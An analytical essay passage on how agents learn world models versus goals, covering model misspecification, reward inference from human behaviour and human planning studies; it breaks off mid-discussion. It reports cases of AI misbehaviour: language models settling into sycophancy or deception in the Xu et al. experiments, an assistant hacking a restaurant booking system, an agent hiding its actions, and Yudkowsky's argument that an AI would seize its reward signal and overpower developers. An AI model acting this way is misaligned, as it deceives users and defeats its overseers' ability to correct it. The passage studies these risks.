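Suppose the Minecraft agent that expects a chest to double its tools stores this belief as a number z and computes the probability of doubling as p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which starts at 99%. When the agent opens the chest and finds the tools unchanged, the loss is −log(1 − p), and its slope with respect to z is p. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 therefore lowers z by p each time. After six openings, the probability of doubling has fallen from 99% to 40%. Nobody had to notice the mistake, because the agent could observe the correct result in the game. The mistaken belief also led the agent to open the chest and so collect the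 data that corrected its model.

Now suppose the world model is accurate, but the utility function counts a wooden pickaxe as a diamond one. The agent predicts that it will make a wooden pickaxe, and it does. The model's average loss is

L = −E[ log T̂(s′ | s, a) ]

where s′ is the state that actually follows. The reward function R doesn't appear in this formula, so no gradient from prediction errors reaches it. Two agents with the same world model and opposite utility functions predict any given experience equally well. The environment does punish some goals, since a robot that values driving off cliffs won't last long. But this pressure only favours goals that keep the robot running, which may have little to do with what its designers wanted.

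### Human feedback as a signal about goals

People can supply the missing signal. A reward model that gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂ typically predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). When the person prefers the answer with the lower score, the loss corrects the scores just as the chest corrects the world model. Human writing also contains much evidence about what people want, and a model trained to predict that writing has to learn some of it. What people want then becomes another fact to learn, but designers still have to connect the agent's utility function to it.

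Experiments on overoptimised reward models give this reply some support, since more preference data and repeated retraining both helped.

The MIRI essay raises two problems with human feedback. The signal records what people judged, so an agent can raise it by deceiving or replacing the judges. People also make systematic errors, which a good predictor of their judgements will learn. Suppose raters approve a confident wrong answer 60% of the time and a careful correct one 50% of the time. With 100 ratings of each, the correct answer gets more approvals about 7% of the time. With 10,000 ratings of each, it practically never does. More data of the same kind therefore makes the reward model more likely to learn the wrong ranking.

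People can discover their own errors, for example by checking answers against a reliable source, and then correct their ratings, so the asymmetry is a matter of degree. The agent corrects its world model every time it opens the chest. To correct a goal, somebody has to look at the result, judge it well and get that judgement into the utility function. Yudkowsky argues that a powerful AI that strongly optimised a human reward signal would kill the people providing it. That conclusion requires that the AI can seize control of the signal and that its goal is the signal itself.

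### When no available belief is true

The other half of the asymmetry, that experience corrects a world model, is also true only within limits, because an agent can learn only what its model can represent. If the true process lies outside the family of hypotheses the agent considers, its model is misspecified, and no amount of data will make it exact.

Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, describe an observer who watches a fair coin but considers only four possible chances of heads: 25%, 30%, 60% and 90%. The observer becomes ever more confident in 60%, the closest fit. After 100 flips with 50 heads, the evidence favours 60% over 30% by about 800 to 1. If the only options are 25% and 75%, which fit equally well, the observer keeps swinging between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

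The coin behaves the same way whatever the observer believes. An agent, by contrast, chooses actions that affect which data it sees, so a wrong belief can lead to actions whose results support that belief. Esponda and Pouzo introduced Berk–Nash equilibrium in 2016 to describe where such a process can come to rest. Let Q(y | a) be the real probability of result y after action a, and let Q_θ(y | a) be the probability under hypothesis θ. The misfit of θ, when the agent takes action a, is the KL divergence

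D(θ, a) = E[ log( Q(y | a) / Q_θ(y | a) ) ]

where the average is over real results. An action a* is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if the agent can hold a belief that meets two conditions:

1. Under that belief, no other action has a higher expected payoff than a*.
2. The belief gives weight only to hypotheses with the smallest possible D(θ, a*).

The second condition requires only the best fit within the family, measured only on data that a* produces. Under fairly general conditions, if a learning agent's behaviour settles on one action, that action is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but the behaviour may never settle.

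In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a seller can charge 2 or 10. It sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high price, for revenues of 68 and 20. The seller assumes that sales equal α − β × price, with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. The true line, 42 − 4 × price, is outside these ranges. If the seller charges 2, the best-fitting line is 40 − 3 × price, which predicts a revenue of 100 at the high price. If it charges 10, every line that fits predicts a revenue of at least 53 at the low price. Whichever price the seller charges, the resulting data lead it to expect more revenue from the other.

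The only equilibrium is a mixture in which the seller charges the high price in 1 period out of 36. The seller keeps seeing data that contradict its model, but these data never correct it. This permanent error causes only a small loss, since the seller earns an average of 66.7, compared with 68 for a perfectly informed seller.

### An agent that overrates itself

Other permanent errors cost much more. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, study an agent that is certain of something false about itself and learns about everything else by Bayes' rule. Imagine a manager who decides how much work to delegate to a team. The right amount depends on how good the team is, which the paper calls the fundamental. Suppose that, apart from random noise,

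output = ability + fundamental − ½ · |action − fundamental|

The manager's real ability and the fundamental are both 0, so the best action is 0, which gives an output of 0. But the manager is certain that their ability is 1. They start with the correct belief about the team, take action 0 and expect an output of 1. When they get 0, they conclude that the team must be worse than they thought. They delegate less, which lowers output further, and they blame the team for that too.

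The table shows this process, assuming for simplicity that the manager sticks with each action long enough for its results to outweigh all earlier data.

| Belief about the fundamental, and action | Output expected | Output obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.67 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| −1.11 | −0.11 | −0.56 |
| −1.41 | −0.41 | −0.70 |
| … | … | … |
| −2 | −1 | −1 |

The process stops at −2. The manager misjudges the team by 2 and loses 1 unit of output in every period, but average output exactly matches their expectation. Heidhues and colleagues show that a statistical test won't reveal the error either, because the differences between predicted and actual output look just like ordinary noise.

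Learning has made the manager worse off here. If their action had been fixed, they would have misjudged the team by only 2/3 and lost nothing. The result is even worse if each unit of mismatch causes a loss of 0.9 instead of 0.5, because the manager then ends up misjudging the team by 10 and losing 9.

A single return to action 0 would expose the error, because the manager's model predicts an output of −2 and the actual output would be 0. But the manager sees no reason to try an action that looks worse. Even if they tried it, they would also have to consider that they might be wrong about their own ability. If they considered this, the average outputs from actions −2, 0 and 1 would be enough to work out both their ability and the fundamental.

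Experience limits the harm from some false beliefs about oneself. A manager who underrates their ability by 1 ends up overrating the team by 2/3 but loses only 1/3, because the results of each overreaction push their belief about the team back toward the truth. Heidhues and colleagues also describe a case with no loss, in which output depends on the manager's effort and the combined ability of manager and team. A manager who overrates themselves then underrates the team by the same amount, so they get the total right and choose the best effort.

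Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, tested the theory on 171 men, mostly students, at the University of Bonn. The men took an IQ test. A week later, they estimated how they had ranked and then made four guesses at a hidden number between −10 and 10. After each guess, they saw a payoff that depended on their real rank, the hidden number and the distance between that number and their guess. Tables showed which combinations of rank and hidden number were consistent with each payoff, so participants could conclude that their rank was lower than they had thought.

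The 79 overconfident participants overestimated their rank by about 30 percentiles on average. Their average first guess was about right, but their second guesses were on average 3.7 too low, their third 4.2 and their fourth 4.5, though the drop from the third to the fourth was too small to distinguish from chance. In control rounds, where the feedback after the second and third guesses did not depend on those guesses, Götte and Kozakiewicz found no evidence that guesses drifted further after the second.

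The drift was about 40% smaller than the theory predicts, because some participants revised their view of their own ability. The share of all participants who judged their rank correctly rose from 7.6% to 25%, although almost 80% of the overconfident ones stayed overconfident. The drift was much weaker when the payoff depended on a stranger's test result instead, partly because participants were more willing to lower their opinion of somebody else. So the drift is weaker when an agent holds the original false belief less firmly.

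Overconfident agents of this kind all err in the same direction, ending up too pessimistic about the fundamental. But they are still trying to maximise output and would change their actions if they accepted the truth about their ability.

Esponda and Pouzo point out that most of this theory takes the agent's family of hypotheses as fixed and assumes that the agent never suspects the family is wrong. Economists have only recently begun to study how agents replace a bad family with a better one. A large neural network can represent far more hypotheses than the manager or the seller, which should remove many of these traps. But the manager's case shows that a model can predict well and still be inaccurate, and an agent whose predictions keep coming true has little reason to look for a better model.

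### Sycophancy and deception in language models

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply Berk–Nash equilibrium to language models. They argue that sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), hallucination and deception can be rational responses to a misspecified world model, and that better rewards alone may not remove them.

In their account of sycophancy, a model chooses between agreeing with a mistaken user and correcting them. Its utility is 1 if a human rater or a reward model approves the answer, and 0 otherwise. The real chance of approval is p_S for a sycophantic answer and p_H for an honest one. The language model, however, assumes that these two chances always add up to 1. It believes that sycophancy wins approval with probability θ and honesty with probability 1 − θ, so it can't represent a world in which raters like both. If a share π of its answers are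 sycophantic, the best-fitting value is

θ = π · p_S + (1 − π) · (1 − p_H)

and the model prefers sycophancy whenever θ is above one half. The table compares it with an agent that knows both chances.

| p_S | p_H | Agent that knows both chances | Agent with the misspecified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | Honest | Honest |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | Sycophantic | Sycophantic |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | Honest | Can settle on either |
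| 0.9 | 0.6 | Sycophantic | Can settle on either |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | Honest | Keeps switching |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | Sycophantic | Keeps switching |

In the third row, an agent that always agrees with users wins approval 60% of the time. It infers that honesty would win approval only 40% of the time, when the real figure is 90%, so it never changes. An agent that starts honest sees 90% approval and stays honest. When raters usually reject both answers, giving either answer makes the other look better, and the agent goes back and forth.

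Xu and colleagues conclude that making honesty more rewarding than sycophancy isn't enough, and that safety requires p_H above one half and p_S below it. This conclusion holds only for an agent that assumes p_H and p_S add up to 1. p_H > p_S would be enough for an agent that estimated them separately and tried both answers often enough.

The table also separates errors of belief from errors of reward. In the third and fifth rows, the reward favours honesty and the false belief causes the error. Wherever p_S is higher than p_H, an agent with perfect knowledge would be sycophantic every time, so the error is in the reward. In the fourth row, the misspecified model can keep an agent honest although the reward favours sycophancy. Xu and colleagues say that human preference data often favour agreement over correctness. If so, much real sycophancy is an error of reward, and a more accurate world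 model would make it worse. Their account of hallucination uses the same mathematics, with fluent falsehoods in place of sycophantic answers.

In the deception case, the agent chooses between an honest action worth 10 and a deceptive one worth 100 if it succeeds and −100 if the agent gets caught. Deception pays if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. The agent learns this chance from experience, but its model allows only a limited range of values. Suppose the range stops at 10% and the true figure is 90%. The agent's estimate then sticks at 10%, so it expects deception to be worth 80 when it is really worth −80, and it keeps deceiving however often it gets caught. If every value in the range is above 45%, the agent is always honest. If the range extends to both sides of 45%, either behaviour can recur, because an honest agent gets no evidence about its chances of getting away with deception.

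The agent in the first case has a false belief, but it also has a utility function that no developer would want, one that values successful deception ten times as much as honesty. The false belief affects only whether the risk of getting caught deters it. With accurate beliefs, the agent would still deceive whenever the real risk was below 45%. Xu and colleagues recommend designing an agent's beliefs so that it can't regard unsafe actions as worthwhile. In this example, that amounts to leaving the bad goal in place and deterring the agent with a pessimistic belief that experience must never correct.

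Xu and colleagues also ran experiments on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. They gave each model a record of its ten most recent actions and their results, without retraining it. In the sycophancy test, the models were almost always honest when raters usually approved honesty and rejected sycophancy, and almost always sycophantic when raters usually did the opposite. They switched between the two most often when both usually failed. These results match the theory, but other explanations fit some of them. A model that simply changes its answer after each failure would also switch often, and one that had tried few honest answers could get stuck on sycophancy without assuming that the chances of approval for honesty and sycophancy add up to 1.

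In the deception test, the researchers set the limits on belief through the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Models with the overconfident prompt chose deception nearly every time, even as the real chance of getting caught approached 100%. Models with the pessimistic prompt almost never deceived, even when the chance was zero. This shows that instructions can override ten recent results, but it is much weaker evidence that ordinary training leaves models with beliefs that experience can't change.

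### Errors that come to light too late, or never

An agent whose hypotheses include the truth can stay wrong if it never sees the relevant evidence. Economists call one form of this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the agent's beliefs fit everything it observes but may be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently. Suppose an agent that fetches water wrongly believes that the nearer of two clean wells is poisoned. It walks to the farther well every day, and nothing it sees there contradicts its belief about the nearer one.

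An agent is likely to try a plan it overrates and discover the mistake, but it leaves an underrated plan untested, so overly pessimistic beliefs tend to last longer than overly optimistic ones. This is reassuring about model exploitation, because exploiting an error also tests it.

The test only works if the agent observes the result. If it delivers poisoned water and leaves before anyone falls ill, all its predictions about the path, the bucket and the delivery come true. The illness never enters its data, so it adds nothing to the prediction loss. A recommendation system has the same problem if its records include clicks and revenue but not users' well-being. An error about an unrecorded consequence can last as long as an error in the utility function, and correcting it also requires somebody to supply the missing signal. Delay causes a milder version of the problem. If the illness takes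 30 days to appear, an agent that delivers water daily makes another 30 deliveries before it can learn of the illness.

Experience sometimes reveals an error too late for the agent to use the correction. Suppose each use of an action gains the agent 1 but carries a 1% risk of an accident that loses it 1,000 and ends its work. On average, the action loses about 9 per use. An agent that is certain there is no risk has a 61% chance of completing 50 uses without an accident. Each safe use matches its prediction, so it sees no evidence against its belief until the accident happens.

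An agent that is unsure about the risk can avoid this without having an accident. If it starts by treating every level of risk from 0% to 100% as equally likely and then sees a record of 50 safe uses, it still puts the risk at about 1.9%. The expected loss is then 19 for a gain of 1, so it declines. With the same caution, it would also decline many safe actions, because 50 safe uses are also consistent with no risk.

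One agent's accident can help others correct their models, and a simulation or small trial may reveal the danger without much harm. Yudkowsky doubts that this works for the most dangerous plans. He argues in the MIRI essay that an AI first considers overpowering its developers as a real option when it expects to succeed. He thinks training against imitations of that situation would produce only shallow fixes, which would fail in a far more capable system. He offers no experiment to support this. Still, a small trial can reveal the danger of a large plan only if it includes whatever would make the large plan fail, and an agent with a wrong model may not know what to include.

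## How an error in the model becomes an error in the goal

Experience can correct an agent's world model without changing its goal only if the two are separate. In Cannell's Minecraft recipe they are only partly separate, because the handwritten utility function counts instances of a concept taken from the world model and scores states the world model predicts. Designers who can't write a goal by hand often infer one from people's behaviour, which requires a model of how people act. In both cases, a flaw in a model can change what the agent pursues.

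### Goals that count a learned concept

Suppose developers search the Minecraft agent's world model and find a variable that is active exactly when the inventory contains a diamond pickaxe. In every recorded game, a diamond pickaxe has a blue icon, can mine obsidian and appears in the game's list of the player's items. The variable could track any of these. The developers can't tell which by testing it on recorded games, because the three always occur together.

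The difference starts to matter when the agent gains new abilities. An agent that can only play the game has to make a pickaxe to get the icon, but one that learns to edit the game's files can draw icons without making anything. If the variable tracks the icon, the utility function rates a screen full of icons above a chest full of tools. The world model may correctly predict that icons will appear and pickaxes won't, so there is no prediction error for experience to correct. TekhneMakre expected this kind of misfit in any agent that directs its own learning.

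A better model may also have no place for the old concept. An ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains. Peter de Blanc pointed out in 2011 that if an agent defines its goal in terms of one ontology and then replaces that ontology, the goal may no longer be well defined. He called this an ontological crisis. One approach he explored was to translate the old utility function through a mapping that matches old states with new ones by how they respond to the agent's actions. If φ(s | s′) is the degree to which new state s′ matches old state s, a translation of this kind gives

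u′(s′) = Σ φ(s | s′) · u(s)

where the sum runs over the old states.

Suppose the agent's improved model distinguishes real pickaxes from ghosts, which appear in the inventory because of a glitch but aren't in the game's records. A player can see a ghost and move it between slots, but it vanishes when used. A translation that matches states by their behaviour might count a ghost as 0.2 of a pickaxe. If a real pickaxe takes ten minutes to make and a ghost takes six seconds, ten minutes of work yields a utility of 1 from real pickaxes or 20 from ghosts. The agent would give up mining just after its model became more accurate. To prevent this, the translation would have to assign a ghost less than a hundredth of a real pickaxe's value.

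Cannell proposed repeating the recipe in each new domain, which means finding the concept again, and the hard part is checking the result. Developers can compare the new concept with the old one, but only on situations that the old model could represent, and it couldn't tell ghosts from pickaxes. They can look for a variable that behaves as they think pickaxes behave, but this works only as far as their beliefs are right. They could also ask the agent to locate its own goal. When TekhneMakre discussed asking a superintelligence which code would achieve a goal, Cannell replied that this replaces trust in the code with trust in the superintelligence, and the same reply applies here.

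Repeating the recipe also requires control over when the agent learns. Developers can stop a game-playing agent after training, find the concept and then let the agent plan. An agent that revises its model while it acts would keep counting the old variable until somebody intervened. Developers could prevent this by freezing the world model during use, but then the agent couldn't use experience to correct the model's ordinary errors.

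### Values that refer to hidden variables

John Wentworth argues that human values in general also depend on latent variables in people's own world models. A latent variable is something a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. For a parent who wants a child to be happy, the child's happiness is a latent variable, since the parent sees only smiles and hears only words. An AI meant to serve human values has to work out what in the real world, if anything, corresponds to each variable. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem.

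Sometimes people want things that don't exist. A medieval patient, for example, might have asked a doctor to balance their humours. A modern doctor would treat the illness, assuming that the patient wanted balanced humours for the sake of health. An AI would need to make many such judgements. This is de Blanc's problem again, except that the old ontology is in a person's head, where developers can't inspect it.

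One objection is that people have no single set of true values to find. Different descriptions of a person may suit different purposes, much as 22/7 and 355/113 are both useful approximations of π. An AI could then aim to satisfy the values in some reasonable description. Wentworth answers that the problem remains even with several sets of values, because each set still refers to latent variables.

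Language models may have made the relevant concepts easier to find, but not much easier to turn into a goal. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan, director of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, recalls an old worry that a robot told to clean a room would sweep away a house of cards. She notes that Gemini, Google's language model, now recognises that the owner probably cares about the house of cards. She now worries that developers have no way to extract such knowledge and make it the agent's target.

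She thinks asking the model is promising but not yet reliable. In one of her examples, the model was asked whether it would make people merely think they were happy if real improvements were too costly. It answered no when it had to explain its answer and yes otherwise.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, rejects the idea that a goal is a marked variable inside the world model. He asks what would attach the mark to the right variable, and what would happen if the model contained no suitable one. In his view, the value function, a learned estimate of how good a situation or plan is, lies outside the world model, as it does in AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor. He places the brain's world model in the cortex and its value function in the striatum. An adult's world model may include a representation of their values, but he considers it distinct from the values themselves,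 just as a representation of an arm is distinct from the arm.

Wentworth partly agreed. People sometimes act against their values and know it at the time, so he tentatively concluded that neither their values nor their estimates of those values directly drive their decisions.

With Byrnes's arrangement, nobody has to find the concept again after the model changes, because rewards keep training the value function. But the value function takes the model's representation of the world as input. If a variable that used to track pickaxes starts to track icons, the value function will overrate icons until further rewards correct it. The agent's goal then depends on whether the source of those rewards distinguishes pickaxes from icons.

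### Rewards for states that never occur

A reward function can give the correct reward for every real state and still mislead a planner, because a flawed world model also predicts states that never occur. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) returns to the game in which a spaceship shoots at targets. This time the bullseyes, worth 20 points each, stay still, but the model predicts each pixel from too small a patch of the previous image. When a bullet hits a target, part of the explosion depends on details outside the patch, so the predicted explosion has the wrong shape.

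No real game contains that image, so a reward function could give it any score and still be accurate about the game. A person who knew the rules would probably write a function that looks for real explosions, which would give the malformed explosion nothing. In the model's predictions, firing at a target then loses a point and earns nothing, so the planner scores higher by not firing. It behaves as if the designer wanted it to save bullets, although the designer's rewards are correct.

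The usual bound on the error in value adds the reward error on real states to a penalty for every wrong state that the model predicts. The penalty assumes that a wrong state always comes with the worst possible reward. Talvitie replaces this with a comparison of rewards. Run the game and the model side by side with the same actions, and let sₜ be the real state and zₜ the model's state after t steps. Then the average error in value is at most

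Σ γᵗ · E| R(sₜ, aₜ) − R̂(zₜ, aₜ) |

where R̂ is the reward function that the planner uses. If R̂ gives the malformed explosion 0, the error at that step is 20. If it gives 20, the error is 0, even though the image is still wrong. The formula contains no separate term for errors in the transition model, and Talvitie proves that it is never looser than the bound that does. The proof covers deterministic environments and sequences of actions that don't depend on the state.

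The remedy, which follows from the formula, is to run the model alongside the game and train R̂ to give each imagined state the reward that the game gave at the same step. Talvitie tested this with a simple planner that tried each possible action, followed it with 50 random continuations of 20 steps, and picked the action with the best average. When the patches were too small, the hand-written reward function failed even if the model had learned to correct its own flawed predictions. When the reward function was also trained on imagined states, the agent did about as well as one that planned with a perfect model. Training on imagined states also worked best when the bullseyes moved and the model couldn't track them.

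So the reward function that works better for planning would look wrong as a description of the game. Like Kieto's adjusted rewards in the battle game, these rewards fit only one flawed model. If the model is retrained, the same malformed image might appear when a bullet misses, and giving it a score of 20 would then encourage wasted shots.

The planner in these tests was also weak, because it averaged over random continuations instead of looking for the best one. A stronger planner could find imagined states that R̂ overrates. For example, a tool counter trained on clear images might count a blurred item in Dreamer 4's imagined inventory as a pickaxe. The model can replay actions from recorded play to produce training pairs for such states, but only for actions that somebody took.

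### Goals inferred with a wrong model of people

Because behaviour alone can't settle what a person wants, an observer needs a model of how people turn goals into actions. The usual choice is noisy rationality, which assumes that people choose better actions more often:

P(a | s) ∝ exp( Q(s, a; θ) )

Here Q is the value of action a in state s, and θ stands for the unknown numbers in the person's reward function. The observer picks the θ that makes the observed actions most probable. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how accurate the model of the person must be for the inferred θ to be roughly right.

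Their first result is discouraging. Take any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of observations. There is a possible person whose behaviour matches the assumed model almost exactly, for every state and every goal, but whose real θ differs from the inferred one by at least half its possible range. (The theorem states a somewhat larger error, which can't occur if the inferred value lies in the middle of the range.)

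Their example works like a heating dial that turns from 0 to 1, where θ is the setting a person likes best. One person likes the cold but is also drawn to a very narrow range of settings at the top of the dial. The observer sees one choice from that range and infers that the person likes heat. The range can be so narrow that the person chooses from it only one time in a million. In that case, the KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the observer's model of it is only about 0.00002, yet the inferred preference is the reverse of the real one.

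Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice. The person's quirk has to affect exactly the actions that were observed, and a typical sample of their choices would rarely include the few it affects.

The second result gives a condition under which small errors stay small. For every action, the logarithm of its probability must form a single hill as θ varies, with a curvature of at least c everywhere. Let θ̂ be the inferred value and θ* the real one, and let D be the average KL divergence between what the person does and what the assumed model predicts for someone with their real goal. Then

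E[ (θ̂ − θ*)² ] ≤ 2D / c

With unlimited data, the proof is short:

1. The observer chooses θ̂ because it gives the person's actions the highest average log probability.
2. The real value θ* therefore scores lower, and the curvature makes the gap at least (c/2) · (θ̂ − θ*)².
3. The gap can't be larger than D, because no prediction scores better on average than the person's real probabilities, and θ* falls short of those by exactly D.

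Hong and colleagues assume the single-hill condition for both the person and the model. In a talk about these results, *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan (2023) conceded that the condition "probably is not true of human behavior, but almost". That doubt is less serious here because this argument needs the condition only for the model, where a designer can check it.

The assumed model can also fail the condition. In a small grid world that Hong and colleagues describe, going up is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. An observer who sees somebody go up therefore has two separate ranges of θ that could explain the move, and a slight error in the model can make the observer choose the wrong one.

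Even with a single hill, the bound is weak when c is tiny, which happens when people's goals barely affect their behaviour. Suppose people who like spicy food choose the left-hand of two similar restaurants 51% of the time, and people who like mild food choose it 49% of the time, but the observer swaps the two figures. D is only 0.0008. After 10,000 visits by people who like spicy food, 5,100 of them to the left-hand restaurant, the observer puts the odds that they like mild food at about 3,000 to 1. If θ runs from 0 for spicy to 1 for mild, c is about 0.0015, and the bound allows an error of 1, the whole range. Unlike in the dial example, the error doesn't depend on an unusual sample, and more data makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

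Hong and colleagues also work out how large D can be if the person is noisily rational but has a false picture of the world:

D ≤ 2 · A · R_max · Δ / (1 − γ)²

A is the number of actions, R_max the largest reward, and Δ the largest total difference between the probabilities the person believes and those the observer assumes they believe. The guarantee depends on the square of the effective horizon, as the older simulation lemma does, so false beliefs can distort long plans the most. The guarantee is very loose. With 5 actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, a Δ of 0.02 allows a D of up to 1,500. By comparison, an observer who assigned a one-in-a-million probability to every action the person took would have a D of only about 14.

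The experiments are therefore better evidence than the formula. In three grid worlds with those settings, an observer had to infer the reward for reaching a goal. The route passed lava, which ended all further reward, and a safer stopping point with a smaller reward. Moves went astray 30% of the time. A simulated person who underestimated this risk headed for the goal more readily than the reward justified, so an observer who assumed the person's beliefs were accurate would overestimate how much they valued the goal. The error in the inferred reward was small when the person's behaviour was close to what the observer assumed, and it grew gradually as the two diverged. Results were similar for short-sighted simulated people.

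Hong and colleagues then recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players didn't allow for gravity properly and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The task was to infer the landing pad's position from their play. Assuming near-perfect play gave the wrong position, but the estimate improved steadily as the researchers mixed more of the imitation program into the assumed model of the players. This is encouraging, but the test was favourable because only one number was unknown and each change moved the assumed model straight toward the true one. Researchers trying to improve a model of people usually don't know which changes will bring it closer to the truth.

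People also make choices without seeing everything that matters. In her later talk, Dragan imagines a user asking an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's reservation with the user's. The user sees only their own name on the list and gives a thumbs up. A learning method that assumes users know what they are approving would infer that this user likes the result, including the hacking.

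### When a belief about people turns into a goal

An agent can treat the goal it has inferred as a belief that it may need to revise. Dragan describes work in her group that treats even a reward function written by a person as evidence of what that person wants, not as the definition of it. An agent built this way can revise its estimate when the user learns about the hacking and objects. If developers instead install the inferred reward as a fixed utility function, the agent may later learn that users hate hacking, but its goal won't change.

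Such an agent also has a reason to hide what it does. As Dragan points out, an agent that honestly misjudges what people want has no such motive, so people get many chances to correct it. A mistake about people that developers have made permanent can therefore become more dangerous as the agent understands people better.

An agent that keeps learning can still become certain of a wrong goal if its model of people is wrong, as in the restaurant example. Letting the agent also revise its model of how people choose would help, but that again requires assumptions beyond what their behaviour shows.

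Designs differ in which of these problems they face:

| Design | Goal depends on a learned concept | May misjudge the reward of imagined states | Depends on a model of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go program with exact rules | No | No | No |
| MuZero playing a video game | No | Less often | No |
| Cannell's recipe | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dreamer 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Language model trained on human ratings | Yes | No | Yes |
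| Planner that keeps inferring what people want | Yes | Yes, if its world model is learned | Yes, but can revise its estimate |

MuZero does better on imagined states because it trains its reward predictions on the states its own model reaches, much as Talvitie recommends. That training covers only action sequences similar to those it has tried. A language model trained on human ratings avoids the problem of imagined states because the reward model scores answers the language model has written.

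MuZero's goal also doesn't depend on finding a concept in its model, because the game supplies the score. But this means developers can't give it a new goal by pointing to something in its model. They need a source of reward that measures the new goal in the real environment and that the agent can't tamper with. The Go program doesn't need such a source because the rules define what counts as a win, but few goals outside games come with such a definition.

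## How people plan with imperfect models, and where they go wrong

People have no exact model of the world, yet they cross cities, build bridges and send spacecraft to other planets. Cannell challenged TekhneMakre to explain how. Psychologists who study human planning can explain part of it. Much of their explanation concerns how little people search, which matters because the dispute is about agents that search a great deal.

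### Leaving most of the world out

A person crossing a living room doesn't think about every object in it. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people first pick the causes and effects worth considering, then plan as though the rest did not exist. They call such a selection a construal. It simplifies the transition model and leaves the utility function alone, so a person who plans with one has a wrong world model and the right goal. The value of planning with construal c is

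VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

Here π_c is the best plan under the construal, U(π_c) is that plan's utility in the real task, and |c| is the number of cause-and-effect relationships the person must keep in mind.

Suppose a maze has three obstacles, and only one blocks the direct route. Someone who ignores all three obstacles walks into that one and needs 20 steps to reach the exit. Someone who plans around it needs 12, and considering the other two doesn't shorten the route further. If each step and each remembered obstacle adds 1 unit of effort, the total effort is 20 for remembering none, 13 for remembering only the one in the way, and 15 for remembering all three.

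Ho and colleagues had 161 people steer a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles, and then rate how aware of each obstacle they had been. On a scale from 0 to 1, awareness rose by about 0.13 for each standard deviation in the probability that a good construal would include the obstacle. People might just notice whatever lies near their route, so another experiment used obstacles that were far from the best route but still mattered for finding it. Afterwards, 78 people saw two obstacles and chose which had been in the maze. The theory predicted how accurate and confident they were. When the researchers removed its predictions from a statistical model of the answers, the fit worsened more than when they removed any of ten alternatives.

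This supports Cannell up to a point. A person can be wrong about most of a maze and still take the shortest route, because the errors don't affect the choice of route. But people in these experiments were ignoring parts of the maze they could see, whereas an agent with a flawed learned model may never have had the missing facts. The formula also defines a construal's value partly by how well its plan performs in reality, and a planner can't calculate this without the full model that the construal was meant to replace. Ho and colleagues leave open how people find good construals.

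Omissions of this kind also bias forecasts toward optimism. Removing obstacles from a maze can shorten the best route but never lengthen it, so a plan made with a construal takes at least as long as the planner expects. If the construal is good, only the forecast is wrong, but a poor construal also leads to a worse route.

### How far ahead people look

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) measured how far ahead people search in a game where two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 million billion unfinished positions, far too many to search completely. The researchers fitted a program to each person's moves. The program scores positions by simple features, looks ahead along promising lines, abandons poor ones and sometimes overlooks a feature.

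The program predicted about 41% of moves outside the data used to fit it. In a separate test, 30 observers who knew the game tried to tell its play from a human's and were right only 55% of the time. The program also searched roughly the same squares that people looked at, with an average correlation of 0.54 among ten players whose eye movements the researchers tracked.

The fitted programs searched four to six moves ahead. This probably overstates how far ahead people plan, since noise builds up along each line of play and makes the later moves vague. The estimated depth fell when van Opheusden and colleagues let the program stop when further search was unlikely to change its decision.

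Thirty people who practised for five sessions improved by 90 points on the Elo scale, a rating system best known from chess. A player rated 90 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 63%. The researchers attribute 36 points of the improvement to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention, while a slight decline in how well people scored positions lowered the rating by about 7. Together, these changes account for about 75 of the 90 points. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, depth and attention also improved with experience, as did the scoring of positions, which had started out worse than in the first group.

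When 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, they searched deeper with the longer limits but played no better. They also overlooked more features when they had 20 seconds, which may have cancelled the benefit of searching deeper.

*Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on these experiments, places them in an old debate about whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. In this game the two skills seem to develop together. Experienced players were better at reconstructing the features that matter for scoring a position, and van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that sharper perception lets these players evaluate more positions in the same time. By contrast, a developer can give a program more search without improving its perception.

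### Stopping at a large loss

People also have to decide which sequences of moves to stop considering, and one of their habits biases that decision in a clear direction. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) showed 46 volunteers six boxes on a screen. From each box, two keys led to two other boxes, and every move had a fixed gain or loss. The volunteers tried to earn as much as possible in two to eight moves, so the longest problems had 256 possible sequences. The largest gain was 140, and reaching it could require a move with a large loss.

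That loss was 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group. In the 140 group, people could always avoid the loss without lowering their total, because an equally good sequence avoided it. In the other groups, avoiding the loss could lower their total. For example, a loss of 70 followed by a gain of 140 is worth 70, but a person who stops planning when they reach the loss values the sequence at −70.

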